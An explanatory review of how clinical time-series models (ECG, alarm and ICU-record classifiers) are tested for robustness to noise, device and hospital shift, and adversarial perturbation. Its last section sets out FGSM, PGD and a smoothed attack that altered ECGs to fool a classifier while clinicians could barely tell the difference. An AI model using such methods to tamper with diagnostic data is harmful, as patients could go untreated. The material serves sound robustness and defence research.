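# Robustness testing of clinical time-series models beyond synthetic perturbations

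## What clinical time-series models do and how their robustness is tested

Clinical time-series models are machine-learning programs that use a patient's measurements in time order to predict something clinically useful, such as a diagnosis, a coming deterioration, or whether a monitor's alarm needs attention. Developers usually test a new model on patients excluded from the training data. Robustness is how well the model's performance holds up beyond that test, when the signal is noisier, the hospital is different, or the patient is harder to classify than most.

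### Three kinds of input

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage as a waveform, using electrodes on the chest and limbs to measure it hundreds of times a second. A standard hospital ECG shows about ten seconds of this voltage from twelve angles, called leads. The EchoNext model uses ECGs to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, a group of faults in the heart's valves, chambers and pressures that doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan. Its developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans from eight New York hospitals, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026).

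Vital signs from bedside monitors are a coarser kind of series. *Evaluating Alarm Classifiers with High-confidence Data Programming* (Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2022) uses heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen data from a children's hospital in Philadelphia, with at most one reading every five seconds. The models in the study classify whether an alarm is suppressible, meaning that it is false, technical or needs no action from staff.

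The third kind is the hospital record, where measurements are recorded when somebody orders them. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) represents the first day of an intensive-care stay as a grid of 84 variables by 24 hours, including blood tests, vital signs, ventilation and drug infusions. Only 10.7% to 15.3% of the 2,016 cells per patient contain an observation. The empty cells get a neutral filler value, and the model receives a second grid, the mask, that marks which cells contain observations. From both grids, it predicts, among other things, whether the patient will die in the following 24 hours.

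### Measuring performance when one outcome is rare

Death in that window is rare. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, Ill and colleagues' test sets averaged about 11,150 stays and 185 such deaths, or 1.7% of stays. The table below uses those totals and a hypothetical model that flags 1,120 stays as high risk.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
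| Not flagged | 65 | 9,965 | 10,030 |
| Total | 185 | 10,965 | 11,150 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here (120 + 9,965) / 11,150, or 90.4%. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged, 120 / 185, or 64.9%. Specificity is the share of survivors that it did not flag, 9,965 / 10,965, or 90.9%. A model that never flagged anyone would be useless, with a sensitivity of zero, but its accuracy would be 98.3%, about eight points higher than this model's.

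Accuracy is also misleading for alarm data. In the Philadelphia recordings, only 3% of high-heart-rate alarms were suppressible, so a filter that silences nothing would be 97% accurate. Among low-oxygen alarms, 81% were suppressible, so a filter could reach 81% accuracy by silencing all of them, including every alarm that needed a response. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, a 2008 review, reports an even greater imbalance than this in an older intensive-care study, where 8% of the 2,942 alarms recorded in 298 hours were true and clinically significant.

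Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold the developers set for flagging a patient. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk by half. This distinction matters when a model is applied to data from a new source. EchoNext had an AUROC of 0.852 on its developers' own data. The 2026 study tested a smaller version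 of it on MIMIC-IV and, as a separate task, recalibrated that version there.

For rare outcomes, Ill and colleagues prefer a third summary, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is only 10.7% in the table, and AUPRC averages precision over the range of thresholds. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the frequency of the outcome. The best model in their comparison reached 0.480 for next-day death in MIMIC-IV, where chance is about 0.017.

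### Four sources of difficulty

Random corruption is damage to the signal that does not depend on the model. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on an ECG classifier of the same name, simulates three kinds: random noise on all twelve leads, with a standard deviation one fifth of the signal's own; a slow wave like the drift that breathing causes; and the blanking of two randomly chosen leads, as if electrodes had come loose.

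An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make a particular model err while the correct label stays the same. The tester typically uses the model's gradients to find the direction in which its output changes fastest. This targeted search can find weaknesses that random noise may miss.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a change in hospital, year, device or mix of patients. *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure* (2025) reports an ECG model with an AUROC of 0.997 at the Korean hospital where it was developed and 0.842 on the American dataset MIMIC-IV. The first figure is probably inflated, because the controls had normal blood markers and no significant heart dysfunction, which excluded many borderline patients. Whether performance appears to drop can also depend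 on the metric. The F1-score, which combines precision and sensitivity, barely changed (0.649 and 0.640), but heart-failure patients made up 7% of the Korean data and 33% of the American data, and a higher share of sick patients raises precision by itself.

Changing the recording device can also shift the data. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (2026) compares eight ECG models on full twelve-lead hospital recordings and on one or two leads, which is all that many portable devices record. On one benchmark, the models scored between 92.0 and 98.6 out of 100 with twelve leads, and between 8.6 and 80.3 with only lead I. The model with the best twelve-lead score fell to 8.7.

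A model can also learn to recognize the recording device instead of the disease. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, trained a classifier on brain recordings in which the recording set-up was correlated with the diagnosis. When they reweighted the same test recordings to reverse the correlation, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22. A control classifier trained without the correlation was unaffected. Removing the component that carried information about the set-up eliminated the weakness but did not change AUROC on ordinary data or across set-ups, so those two standard tests would not have revealed the fault.

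The remaining source of difficulty is the individual natural hard case, a real, unaltered recording that tends to make models err. It may come from the same ward and monitor as the easy recordings. In *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) argue that medical models most need to handle such cases, and that artificial cases resemble them poorly.

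Researchers have given these sources very unequal attention. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies and found eight meanings of "robustness", including altered inputs, missing data, adversarial attacks and shifts to external data. Altered inputs were the most common, at 27% of the applications they counted. None of the eight covers individual hard cases. Physiological signals made up under 8% of the applications, compared with 32% for images, the most common data type.

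### Sampled or constructed, structured or unstructured

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, classify robustness tests for time-series forecasting in two ways. The first is whether the tester samples a deviation from a distribution or constructs it with an explicit rule. The second is whether the deviation treats each time point and variable independently or has structure, which can be a shape over time, a link between variables, or a cause whose effects spread.

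Their subject is forecasting, but every cell has clinical examples. In the structured and constructed cell, *LVCG* (2026), a paper on learning from ECGs, simulates misplaced electrodes by rotating the geometry that relates the leads to the heart, so all the leads change together as they would on a real chest. Performance held under moderate changes but collapsed under extreme ones, such as a rotation of 150 degrees.

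| | Sampled | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Random noise on ECG leads (*TRACE*) | Adversarial perturbation of an ECG |
| Structured | Heart-failure model moved from Korea to MIMIC-IV | Simulated electrode misplacement (*LVCG*) |

Zhao and colleagues criticise three of the cells. Independent noise cannot express a fault that unfolds over time. Adversarial perturbations have no physical meaning. Data from another hospital or year are real, but the tester cannot vary the severity of the shift. They therefore favour the fourth cell, where a rule with named settings produces the fault at a chosen severity. The obvious objection is that a constructed fault is only the researcher's idea of a fault. They reply that a constructed fault is realistic if it reproduces the structure of a failure, however it was produced. That is reasonable, but someone still has to check that the structure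 is right, and *LVCG* states that testing on patients with documented electrode misplacement has yet to be done.

Some tests also don't fit the scheme neatly. The slow drift in *TRACE* has a shape in time and is identical across all twelve leads, so it belongs with the structured, constructed tests, although it is in the same experiment as the random noise. The distinction seems to matter there, because *TRACE* beat the models trained in the same way on all three datasets under noise and blanked leads, but on only one under drift. PhysioTRACE's reweighting gives the tester control over the shift without altering any recording. Natural hard cases fit worst, since nobody constructs them, but someone has to select them because a random sample contains too few.

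### Why a "small" change is hard to define

Adversarial perturbations come from research on images. The tester looks for a change δ, smaller than a limit ε, that makes the model err when added to an input x. The limit is meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel changes by more than a barely visible amount.

The size of a change in an ECG is a poor guide to its clinical importance. A rise of about 0.1 millivolts in the segment after the main spike can be a sign of a heart attack, even though the spike itself is often around 1 millivolt. Large changes can be harmless. The drift in *TRACE* is about three and a half times the size of the random noise (0.71 versus 0.2 of the signal's standard deviation), but a routine filter removes the drift. Pugh and colleagues go further in the 2023 paper, arguing that adding small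 distortions to medical time series usually produces invalid, unrealistic examples.

Balendran and colleagues are less pessimistic about ECGs, which they group with images as data that suit adversarial attacks, because a person can look at the altered trace and see whether it still has the same form. This is a fair point, and it suggests showing altered recordings to cardiologists. That would not help much with a table of blood results, where an edit that looks trivial can change the correct label. Ill and colleagues define kidney injury partly by a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. If a patient's value goes from 1.0 on the first day to 1.2 on the second, the correct label is no injury. Changing the first value to 0.9 makes the correct label injury by that definition, so a model would be right to change its prediction.

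Missing values are a further difficulty because, in a hospital record, the decision to measure something is itself informative. Ill and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict death in hospital from only the mask, which shows which values were measured. It reached an AUPRC of 0.301, where chance is about 0.117, and 0.404 when the values were added. A doctor who orders a test is often worried, so deleting cells at random, a common robustness test, removes traces of clinical judgement along with the numbers. There is also no natural way to measure the distance between "measured and normal" and "never measured". The pattern of missing values may also reflect local routine or lost data, in which case a model that depends on it could fail at a hospital with other habits. *VitalBench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting vital signs during surgery, has one track, out of three, that uses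 records with real rather than simulated gaps, caused by sensor dropout and incomplete documentation. Another track tests models at a second medical centre.

### Two open questions

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on constructed faults and found that the models most accurate on clean data tended to be the least robust. None of its six datasets is clinical, and its robustness ranking uses the growth in each model's error relative to its error on clean data, which penalizes models that start out accurate. A naive forecaster that ranked last on clean data came fourth for robustness with an average error under faults of 129.5, while the model ranked last for robustness had an error of only 83.2. Researchers working on image classifiers addressed the same problem by measuring effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy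 would predict. The faults in *TS-Fault* are also synthetic, so the ranking cannot show which models would do well when a real sensor fails.

Testing on real hard cases also requires trustworthy labels, and expert review is slow and expensive. In 2023, Pugh and colleagues proposed starting instead with labelling functions, which are clinicians' rules of thumb written as code. Combining these functions gives every recording a label and a degree of confidence at little cost, and low confidence can point to the hard cases. But the combined label is also most often wrong in those cases, so a model that disagrees with it there may well be correct.

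## Heart recordings with added noise and recordings from real wearable devices

Testers can avoid the labelling problem by adding noise to recordings that experts have already labelled. Moody, Muldrow and Mark published the classic test of this kind for ECGs in 1984, and researchers still use their noise recordings.

### The noise stress test

Moody and his colleagues recorded real noise for the *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, whereas many later tests generate noise on a computer. According to the database's page on PhysioNet, a public archive, physically active volunteers wore standard ECG recorders with electrodes placed on their limbs where the heartbeat did not show. This gave half an hour each of three kinds of noise. Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace. Muscle artefact is electrical activity from muscles other than the heart, and its frequencies overlap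 those of the ECG. Electrode motion artefact is usually the most troublesome, because it can look like an abnormal heartbeat and simple filters cannot easily remove it.

Adding electrode noise at six levels to each of two clean half-hour ECGs gives twelve test recordings. Each recording starts with five clean minutes and then alternates two noisy minutes with two clean ones, so the tester can also see how quickly a program recovers after the noise stops.

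The level is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. PhysioNet's *nst*, the manual for the program that does the mixing, gives the formula:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (S / a²N)

S is the power of the heart signal, N is the power of the noise recording, and a is the factor by which the program multiplies the noise before adding it to the signal. The program calculates S as h²/8, where h is the peak-to-trough height of the heartbeat's main spike. To get N, it cuts the noise into one-second pieces, subtracts each piece's average, and squares the typical (root-mean-square) size of what remains.

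Suppose the spike is 1 millivolt high and the noise has a typical size of 0.1 millivolts. Then S is 0.125 and N is 0.01. For an SNR of 6 decibels, S / a²N has to equal 10^0.6, or 3.98, so a² is 3.14 and a is 1.77. The program therefore adds noise with a typical size of 0.18 millivolts. The same calculation for other levels gives:

| SNR | Multiplier a | Typical size of added noise |
|---|---|---|
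| 24 dB | 0.22 | 0.02 mV |
| 6 dB | 1.77 | 0.18 mV |
| 0 dB | 3.54 | 0.35 mV |
| −6 dB | 7.05 | 0.71 mV |

These definitions suit programs that locate heartbeats, which depend mainly on the height of the spike. At 6 decibels, however, the noise is nearly twice the 0.1 millivolt shift that can indicate a heart attack, so a recording may be useless for that diagnosis even if its beats are still easy to count. Subtracting the average of each second also removes most of the slow drift from N. PhysioNet does this deliberately because drift rarely affects beat detectors, but a recording can therefore contain a lot of drift and still get a good SNR. The documented ratios have also been wrong in the past. When PhysioNet recalculated them for an early set of test recordings, the results did not match the documentation, and the two signals within one recording differed by five to seven decibels.

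### What the design controls and what it leaves out

A tester can run the same program on the same ECG with and without added noise, so any new error must come from the noise. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* notes that with ordinary noisy recordings, nobody can tell which errors the program would have made without the noise. The tester can also raise the noise step by step to find the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which performance is still acceptable. EC38, a standard for portable ECG equipment, requires manufacturers to report results on these recordings with added noise but sets no pass mark.

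The labels come from the clean originals, so they remain available even when a person could no longer read the noisy trace. At the worst noise levels, a model may therefore be marked wrong on a recording that no longer contains the information needed to label it.

PhysioNet accepts the criticisms that some noise does more than add to the signal and that the added noise may differ from noise in the clinic. It replies that most troublesome noise is additive, and that the volunteers' muscle noise looks the same as the noise in ordinary portable recordings, in both shape and frequencies. This is a good defence of the noise, but the test has larger gaps. The twelve standard recordings come from only two ECGs, and the recorder, electrode positions and mix of patients never change. Real noise also coincides with changes in the patient. Physical exertion, for example, produces both noise and episodes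 of poor blood supply to the heart, and adding noise to arbitrary recordings breaks that connection.

### Training with noise

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks with the same noise recordings in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. They used ECGs from 2,678 people, of whom 976 had atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), 784 had a lowered segment after the main spike, and 918 were normal. After filtering out existing noise, they added baseline wander, electrode motion, muscle noise (which they call motion artefact) or all three together. They scaled the combined noise to a random SNR between 5 and 10 decibels and used the same multiplier for each single type, so the single types were generally milder than the combination.

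Venton and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on photographs, and retrained only its final layers. Because the network takes images as input, they converted one lead of each ECG into a picture. They tried two kinds: a scalogram, which shows the frequencies in the signal over time, and an attractor, which shows the shape of the heartbeat without its rate.

When the training and test data were both clean, the F1-score was 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors. When both contained combined noise, the scores were 0.77 and 0.65. The score fell most, by up to 0.18, when a network trained on clean ECGs was tested on noisy ones. It fell by less than 0.05 when a network trained on noisy ECGs was tested on clean ones.

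This supports putting noisy ECGs in the training data, but the test was easier than it looks because the network must have trained on much of the same noise. Venton and colleagues had only half an hour of each type of noise, and the 2,678 recordings, each at least eight seconds long, needed about six hours. The network's robustness to noise from a different recorder is unknown.

*An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning* describes a result from Khunte and colleagues, who extracted one lead from hospital ECGs and added noise from the MIT-BIH recordings and from a handheld device. Their noise-adapted model detected weak pumping of the left ventricle with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for a standard model. A similar doubt applies to this result, because it is unclear whether any of the test recordings came directly from a wearable device.

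### How rankings change with the type of corruption

In 2026, *TRACE* compared ten models on three ECG datasets using simulated corruption. It added random noise or slow drift, or blanked leads (masking), only in the test recordings, and retrained no model. The noise is an independent Gaussian value at every sample, with a typical size of 0.2 times the lead's standard deviation. The drift is a 0.2-hertz sine wave with an amplitude of one standard deviation, so it completes two cycles in ten seconds.

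The noise has an SNR of about 14 decibels and the drift about 3, measured by average power. These figures are not comparable with PhysioNet's, which depend on the height of the spike. The testers set each model's decision thresholds on clean data and did not adjust them afterwards. The table gives F1-scores out of 100, averaged over diagnoses, for six of the models on PTB-XL, a German dataset.

| Model | Clean | Noise | Drift | Masking |
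|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| ResNet1D | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| Transformer1D | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 66.2 |
| MAE | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |

Noise barely changed the ranking of the ten models. The rank correlation between their clean and noisy scores is 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between their noisy scores and their scores under drift is −0.22. ECGFounder, which its developers pretrained on more than ten million ECGs, had the largest drop in score under noise and the smallest under drift. ResNet1D's score fell by 0.4 points under noise and by almost 42 under drift. Calling a model "robust to noise" therefore makes little sense without specifying the type of noise.

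The random noise was probably too mild a test on this dataset, because independent errors at 500 samples per second largely cancel out when a network averages neighbouring samples, unlike the smooth changes an attacker can compute. The same noise did more damage elsewhere, and the Inception1D model lost 13 points on a dataset from the US state of Georgia. The drift may be too harsh a test, since it bypasses the filter that would normally remove it.

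A model can also score high under corruption simply because it scores high without it. On the Georgia data, masking lowered TRACE's score by 8.6 points and that of another model, SimCLR, by only 1.9, yet TRACE still finished ahead (58.8 to 54.7) because it started almost eleven points higher. *TRACE* attributes the model's resistance to a design in which each diagnosis uses its own section of the model's internal representation. But one shared encoder produces all the sections from all twelve leads, and the robustness comparison doesn't include a version of the model without separate sections, so this explanation remains a guess.

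### Recordings from real devices

*An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* tests eight foundation models on recordings from real wearable devices. Foundation models are large models pretrained for later adaptation to many tasks. Seven of the eight were already published, and the other is a new model called RELAY. All eight learned their diagnostic labels from twelve-lead hospital ECGs in PTB-XL. The paper then applies them, without retraining, to 8,528 recordings from a handheld device and 58,657 ten-second windows from an adhesive patch. The handheld device records approximately lead I, while the patch's lead matches none of the standard twelve.

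The table shows AUROC for heart-rhythm labels. The second column is a synthetic test that uses only lead I of the hospital ECGs.

| Model | Hospital, 12 leads | Hospital, lead I only | Handheld | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.973 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.963 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ECG-CPC | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.959 | 0.597 | 0.612 | 0.572 |
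| RELAY | 0.956 | 0.812 | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ST-MEM | 0.951 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| MERL | 0.912 | 0.506 | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.884 | 0.555 | 0.413 | 0.493 |

A model's score on twelve-lead recordings poorly predicts its score on the device recordings. ECG-CPC and RELAY score almost the same on the hospital recordings, but RELAY scores 0.28 higher on the handheld recordings. ECGFM-KED does worse than chance there.

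Scores on the simulated single lead predict handheld-device scores better than twelve-lead scores do. The same three models rank highest on the simulated lead and the handheld device, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.69, compared with 0.55 between the twelve-lead and handheld scores. Correlations with each model's average over all 24 classification benchmarks in the study are 0.90 for the simulated lead and 0.45 for the twelve leads. These estimates are imprecise because there are only eight models, and five of them score 0.60 or less on the simulated lead, so their relative order means little. Still, the result suggests that a synthetic change can be informative when it reproduces the main feature of the real shift, which here is the loss of eleven leads.

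Withholding leads from a hospital ECG is less informative about performance on the patch, because it cannot reproduce the ambiguity in how to label the patch's signal. ST-MEM requires its input to be labeled as a standard lead, and no standard lead matches the patch. ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on which lead the testers assigned.

The three best models did about as well on the handheld recordings as on the simulated lead. The comparison is rough, because the hospital data have twelve rhythm labels and the handheld data only two. Still, it gives no sign that the device's noise and hardware reduced these models' performance much beyond the effect of the missing leads. If so, tests with added noise would cover only a minor part of this shift, at least for rhythm. Noise could matter more for diagnoses that depend on small changes in the waveform, but the labels in both device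 datasets are almost all for rhythm and early beats.

The way a test represents missing leads also affects the measured performance. Most of the published models need twelve inputs, so the testers filled the absent leads with zeros, as in the masking test in *TRACE*. In a separate experiment, they gave one trained version of RELAY a single random lead. AUROC was 0.849 when they left out the other eleven leads and 0.787 when they filled them with zeros. A flat line reasonably imitates a loose electrode, but a single-lead device doesn't produce flat lines for the leads it lacks, so part of the measured loss comes from the zeros. Developers who know in advance which leads will be available can avoid most of the loss. In a 2021 competition whose entrants trained models specifically for two leads, scores differed by less than 2% from those with twelve.

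AUROC does not measure how well a model performs at the single threshold a clinic has to choose. The testers set each model's threshold for atrial fibrillation so that 90% of unaffected patients in the twelve-lead data would test negative. With these thresholds, four of the published models flagged nearly everyone on the handheld recordings, and the other three detected at most 11% of the cases. RELAY detected 98.7% of cases but also flagged 59% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation. When the testers set the thresholds on simulated lead I instead, ECG-JEPA overtook RELAY. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 79.9%, compared with 73.7% for RELAY. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the developer knows which lead the device will record.

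### Moving between patient cohorts

Moving a model to a different hospital can hurt its performance just as much, even when all twelve leads are present. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 5.2 million ECGs from the United States, Brazil and China. They used contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent two ECGs from the same patient similarly and ECGs from different patients differently. They compared cohorts by predicting age and sex, which every cohort records.

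The model pretrained on all the cohorts did best when Khattak and colleagues trained and tested the final classifier within one cohort, with an average AUROC of 0.955 for predicting sex. When they trained a classifier on data from a Boston hospital and tested it abroad, AUROC fell to 0.598 in Brazil and 0.652 in Shanghai. The average error in predicted age was 24.0 years in Brazil and 14.5 years in Shanghai.

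The likely cause was differences in recording equipment. When a training batch mixes hospitals, the easiest way to distinguish two patients may be by the machine that recorded them. The model's internal representations clustered by cohort, and the clusters appeared to follow the recording hardware more than the patients' demographics. Khattak and colleagues therefore repeated the pretraining with each batch drawn from a single cohort. AUROC rose to 0.927 in Brazil and 0.935 in Shanghai, and the age errors fell to 7.9 and 7.2 years. Such a large recovery from the same ECGs is good evidence that the model had been using hospital-specific features. A test within one cohort would have missed this fault, as with PhysioTRACE's brain recordings.

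Recordings differ between patients as well as between devices. *Beyond MIT-BIH*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports on heartbeat classifiers applied to a dataset of 6,871 twelve-lead ECGs. The classifiers found 93.0% of the recordings with early beats from the heart's lower chambers, but only 50.1% of the recordings they flagged had them. The false positives came mainly from patients with right bundle branch block (a conduction fault), atrial fibrillation, or early beats from the upper chambers. Adding noise to an existing test set would not have revealed this, because the patients stay the same.

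### The missing comparison

Published results do not settle whether the models that withstand added noise also transfer better to real devices. ECGFounder is the only model in both *TRACE* and the RELAY comparison. In *TRACE*, it ranked eighth of ten under random noise on PTB-XL and first under drift. In the RELAY comparison, it ranked third of eight on the handheld device and fourth on the patch. One model is not enough to show a correlation, and the two studies also adapted it differently and tested different labels. PhysioNet lists a 2026 paper by Park, Cho and colleagues that covers both noise and a change of database for lightweight arrhythmia classifiers. No study found so far tests the same ECG foundation models both with added noise and on real devices.

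The data already exist to test whether scores on noisy recordings predict device performance better than scores on clean lead I recordings do. A tester could take the eight models in the RELAY comparison, reduce the PTB-XL test recordings to lead I, and score each model on atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm, the two labels that both device datasets share. The tester would then add the recorded wander, muscle noise and electrode noise at PhysioNet's six levels, along with the random noise and drift from *TRACE*, and score the models again. Finally, the tester would compare both sets of scores with the models' scores on the handheld and patch recordings. Researchers have made similar comparisons for image classifiers, with many more models.

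Eight models would also be too few here, because a rank correlation across eight models has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Several dozen would be better, and testers could produce them by varying the architecture and the pretraining data.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Testers could estimate a device's own noise by subtracting a patient's median heartbeat from the device recording, and add what remains to hospital ECGs. They could also record the same patients on a hospital machine and a wearable device at the same time. Both sets would then have the same patients and diagnoses, so a drop in performance would have to come from the recording.

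## Heart recordings altered to deceive a classifier

An adversarial perturbation can degrade an ECG classifier's performance more than random noise of the same size. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute one that leaves few signs a cardiologist could notice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020, and developers of ECG defences still test against its method.

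The recordings are 8,528 handheld, single-lead ECGs from a 2017 PhysioNet competition, later also used in the RELAY comparison. They last from 9 to about 60 seconds and are labelled as normal rhythm (5,076 recordings), atrial fibrillation (758), another rhythm (2,415) or noise (279). Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network on 90% of them. On the remaining 10%, the network had an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1-score of 0.87.

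### Following the gradient

The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the recording, f is the network and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from y. Its gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each voltage sample, which gives how fast the loss changes as that sample increases. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry, moving the sample up by the full limit ε if the sign is positive and down by ε if it is negative.

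The attack changes every sample in the direction that raises the loss, so tiny changes add up. If a recording has 9,000 samples, each with an equally strong effect on the loss, the attack raises the loss, to a first approximation, by 9,000 times the effect of one sample. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their total effect is typically about 95 (√9,000) times that of one sample. A model can therefore lose almost no performance under random noise, as several did in *TRACE*, and still be easy to attack.

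This estimate treats the network as linear, which is accurate only for small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x′ᵢ = Clip(x′ᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x′ᵢ₋₁), y)))

The step size is α, and Clip keeps every sample within ε of its original value. Both methods require full access to the network. They remain the standard baselines for attacks on time-series classifiers, according to *GENADA* (2026).

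### From square waves to smooth changes

PGD attacks leave visible traces on an ECG. Han and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with a step size of 1 and a perturbation limit of 10, both in the units of the input. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there. If the neighbouring sample's gradient keeps the opposite sign, their perturbations end up 20 units apart. The result is square waves that no heart produces, and they are easy to see where the trace should be smooth. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) also concluded in *ECGadv* that attacks designed for images do not carry over directly to ECGs.

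Han and colleagues removed the jumps with Gaussian kernels. A kernel replaces each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of the values around it, where a neighbour j samples away gets a weight proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²). They averaged the results of five kernels, with widths of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and σ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

Even the narrowest kernel greatly changes a square wave. A jump from −10 to 10 becomes −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10, so the largest step between neighbouring samples falls from 20 units to 8. A perturbation that alternates between −10 and 10 at every sample shrinks to one that alternates between about −0.2 and 0.2.

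That second result is a problem for the attacker, because smoothing a finished perturbation can erase the part that changed the diagnosis. Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the optimisation:

x_adv(θ) = x + (1/5) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

The symbol ⊛ stands for the weighted averaging, and K(sᵢ, σᵢ) is the kernel of size sᵢ. The attacker adjusts θ, a raw perturbation that is smoothed before it is added to the recording, to maximise the classifier's loss on the altered recording. The search starts from the PGD perturbation and runs for another 40 steps. Patterns that the kernels would erase don't raise the loss, so the search produces slower waves that remain after smoothing. Each kernel's weights sum to 1, so the smoothed change also stays within the limit of 10.

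### The network's errors and the clinicians' judgements

For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack succeeded only if the network diagnosed normal rhythm, an error that could leave a patient at risk of stroke untreated. For the other recordings, any wrong label counted as a success. The smooth attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

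A medicine specialist and a cardiac electrophysiologist then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the 250 pairs (98.6%). This is good evidence that the attack did not change the correct label, which limiting the size of the change cannot guarantee for an ECG. It is weaker evidence about how clinicians would diagnose an altered recording on its own, because they saw each one beside its original.

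The specialists also tried to tell altered recordings from originals in 100 pairs for each method. They identified 95% of the ordinary PGD examples and 62% of the smooth ones (65% for the heart specialist), where guessing would give 50%. Guessing would very rarely produce 62% across 200 judgements, so Han and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe the smooth examples as indistinguishable from the originals.

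### Which features the network uses

Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation mainly from irregular gaps between the heartbeat's main spikes and from the absence of the small P wave before each spike. Han and colleagues point out that a small perturbation barely changes these coarse features. A network that relied on them would have been much harder to attack, so this network must depend heavily on finer detail that doctors do not use.

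Such detail may still help predict the label. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe the leading explanation of adversarial examples, which is that data contain patterns that mean nothing to people but correlate well with the labels. Training rewards accuracy on the available data, so it does not favor the patterns a doctor would choose. Wiedeman and Wang argue that a new recorder or hospital could break these correlations without any attacker, putting patients at risk, but they do not measure how often this happens.

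Han and colleagues come closest to measuring how common adversarial examples are, and argue that they "are not rare". They took one successful attack, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 variants. Joining the left half of one variant to the right half of another also produced errors, as did drawing random values from the band that the variants covered. Across the test set, 87.6% of the successful attacks remained effective after noise was added.

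These experiments show that a wide range of inputs similar to a successful attack also fool the classifier, so the attack does not depend on exact voltages. But every variant starts from a perturbation the attacker has already optimised. Estimating how often such inputs arise naturally would require adding random smooth changes of the same size to unaltered recordings, and Han and colleagues report no such test. Results from another ECG network suggest that random changes seldom have the same effect. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) attacked their own network, CASLCNet, on heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database. Under the same limit on the size of the change, white noise lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 91.6%, and PGD lowered it to 85.3%.

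*When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested classifiers of brain recordings against larger disturbances. Strong sensor noise and lost channels reduced accuracy about as much as the PGD attack did in all nine subjects, so models can fail this badly without an attacker. The comparison cannot show that the disturbances and the attack cause failure through the same fine details, because a lost channel also removes information that any reader of the recording would need.

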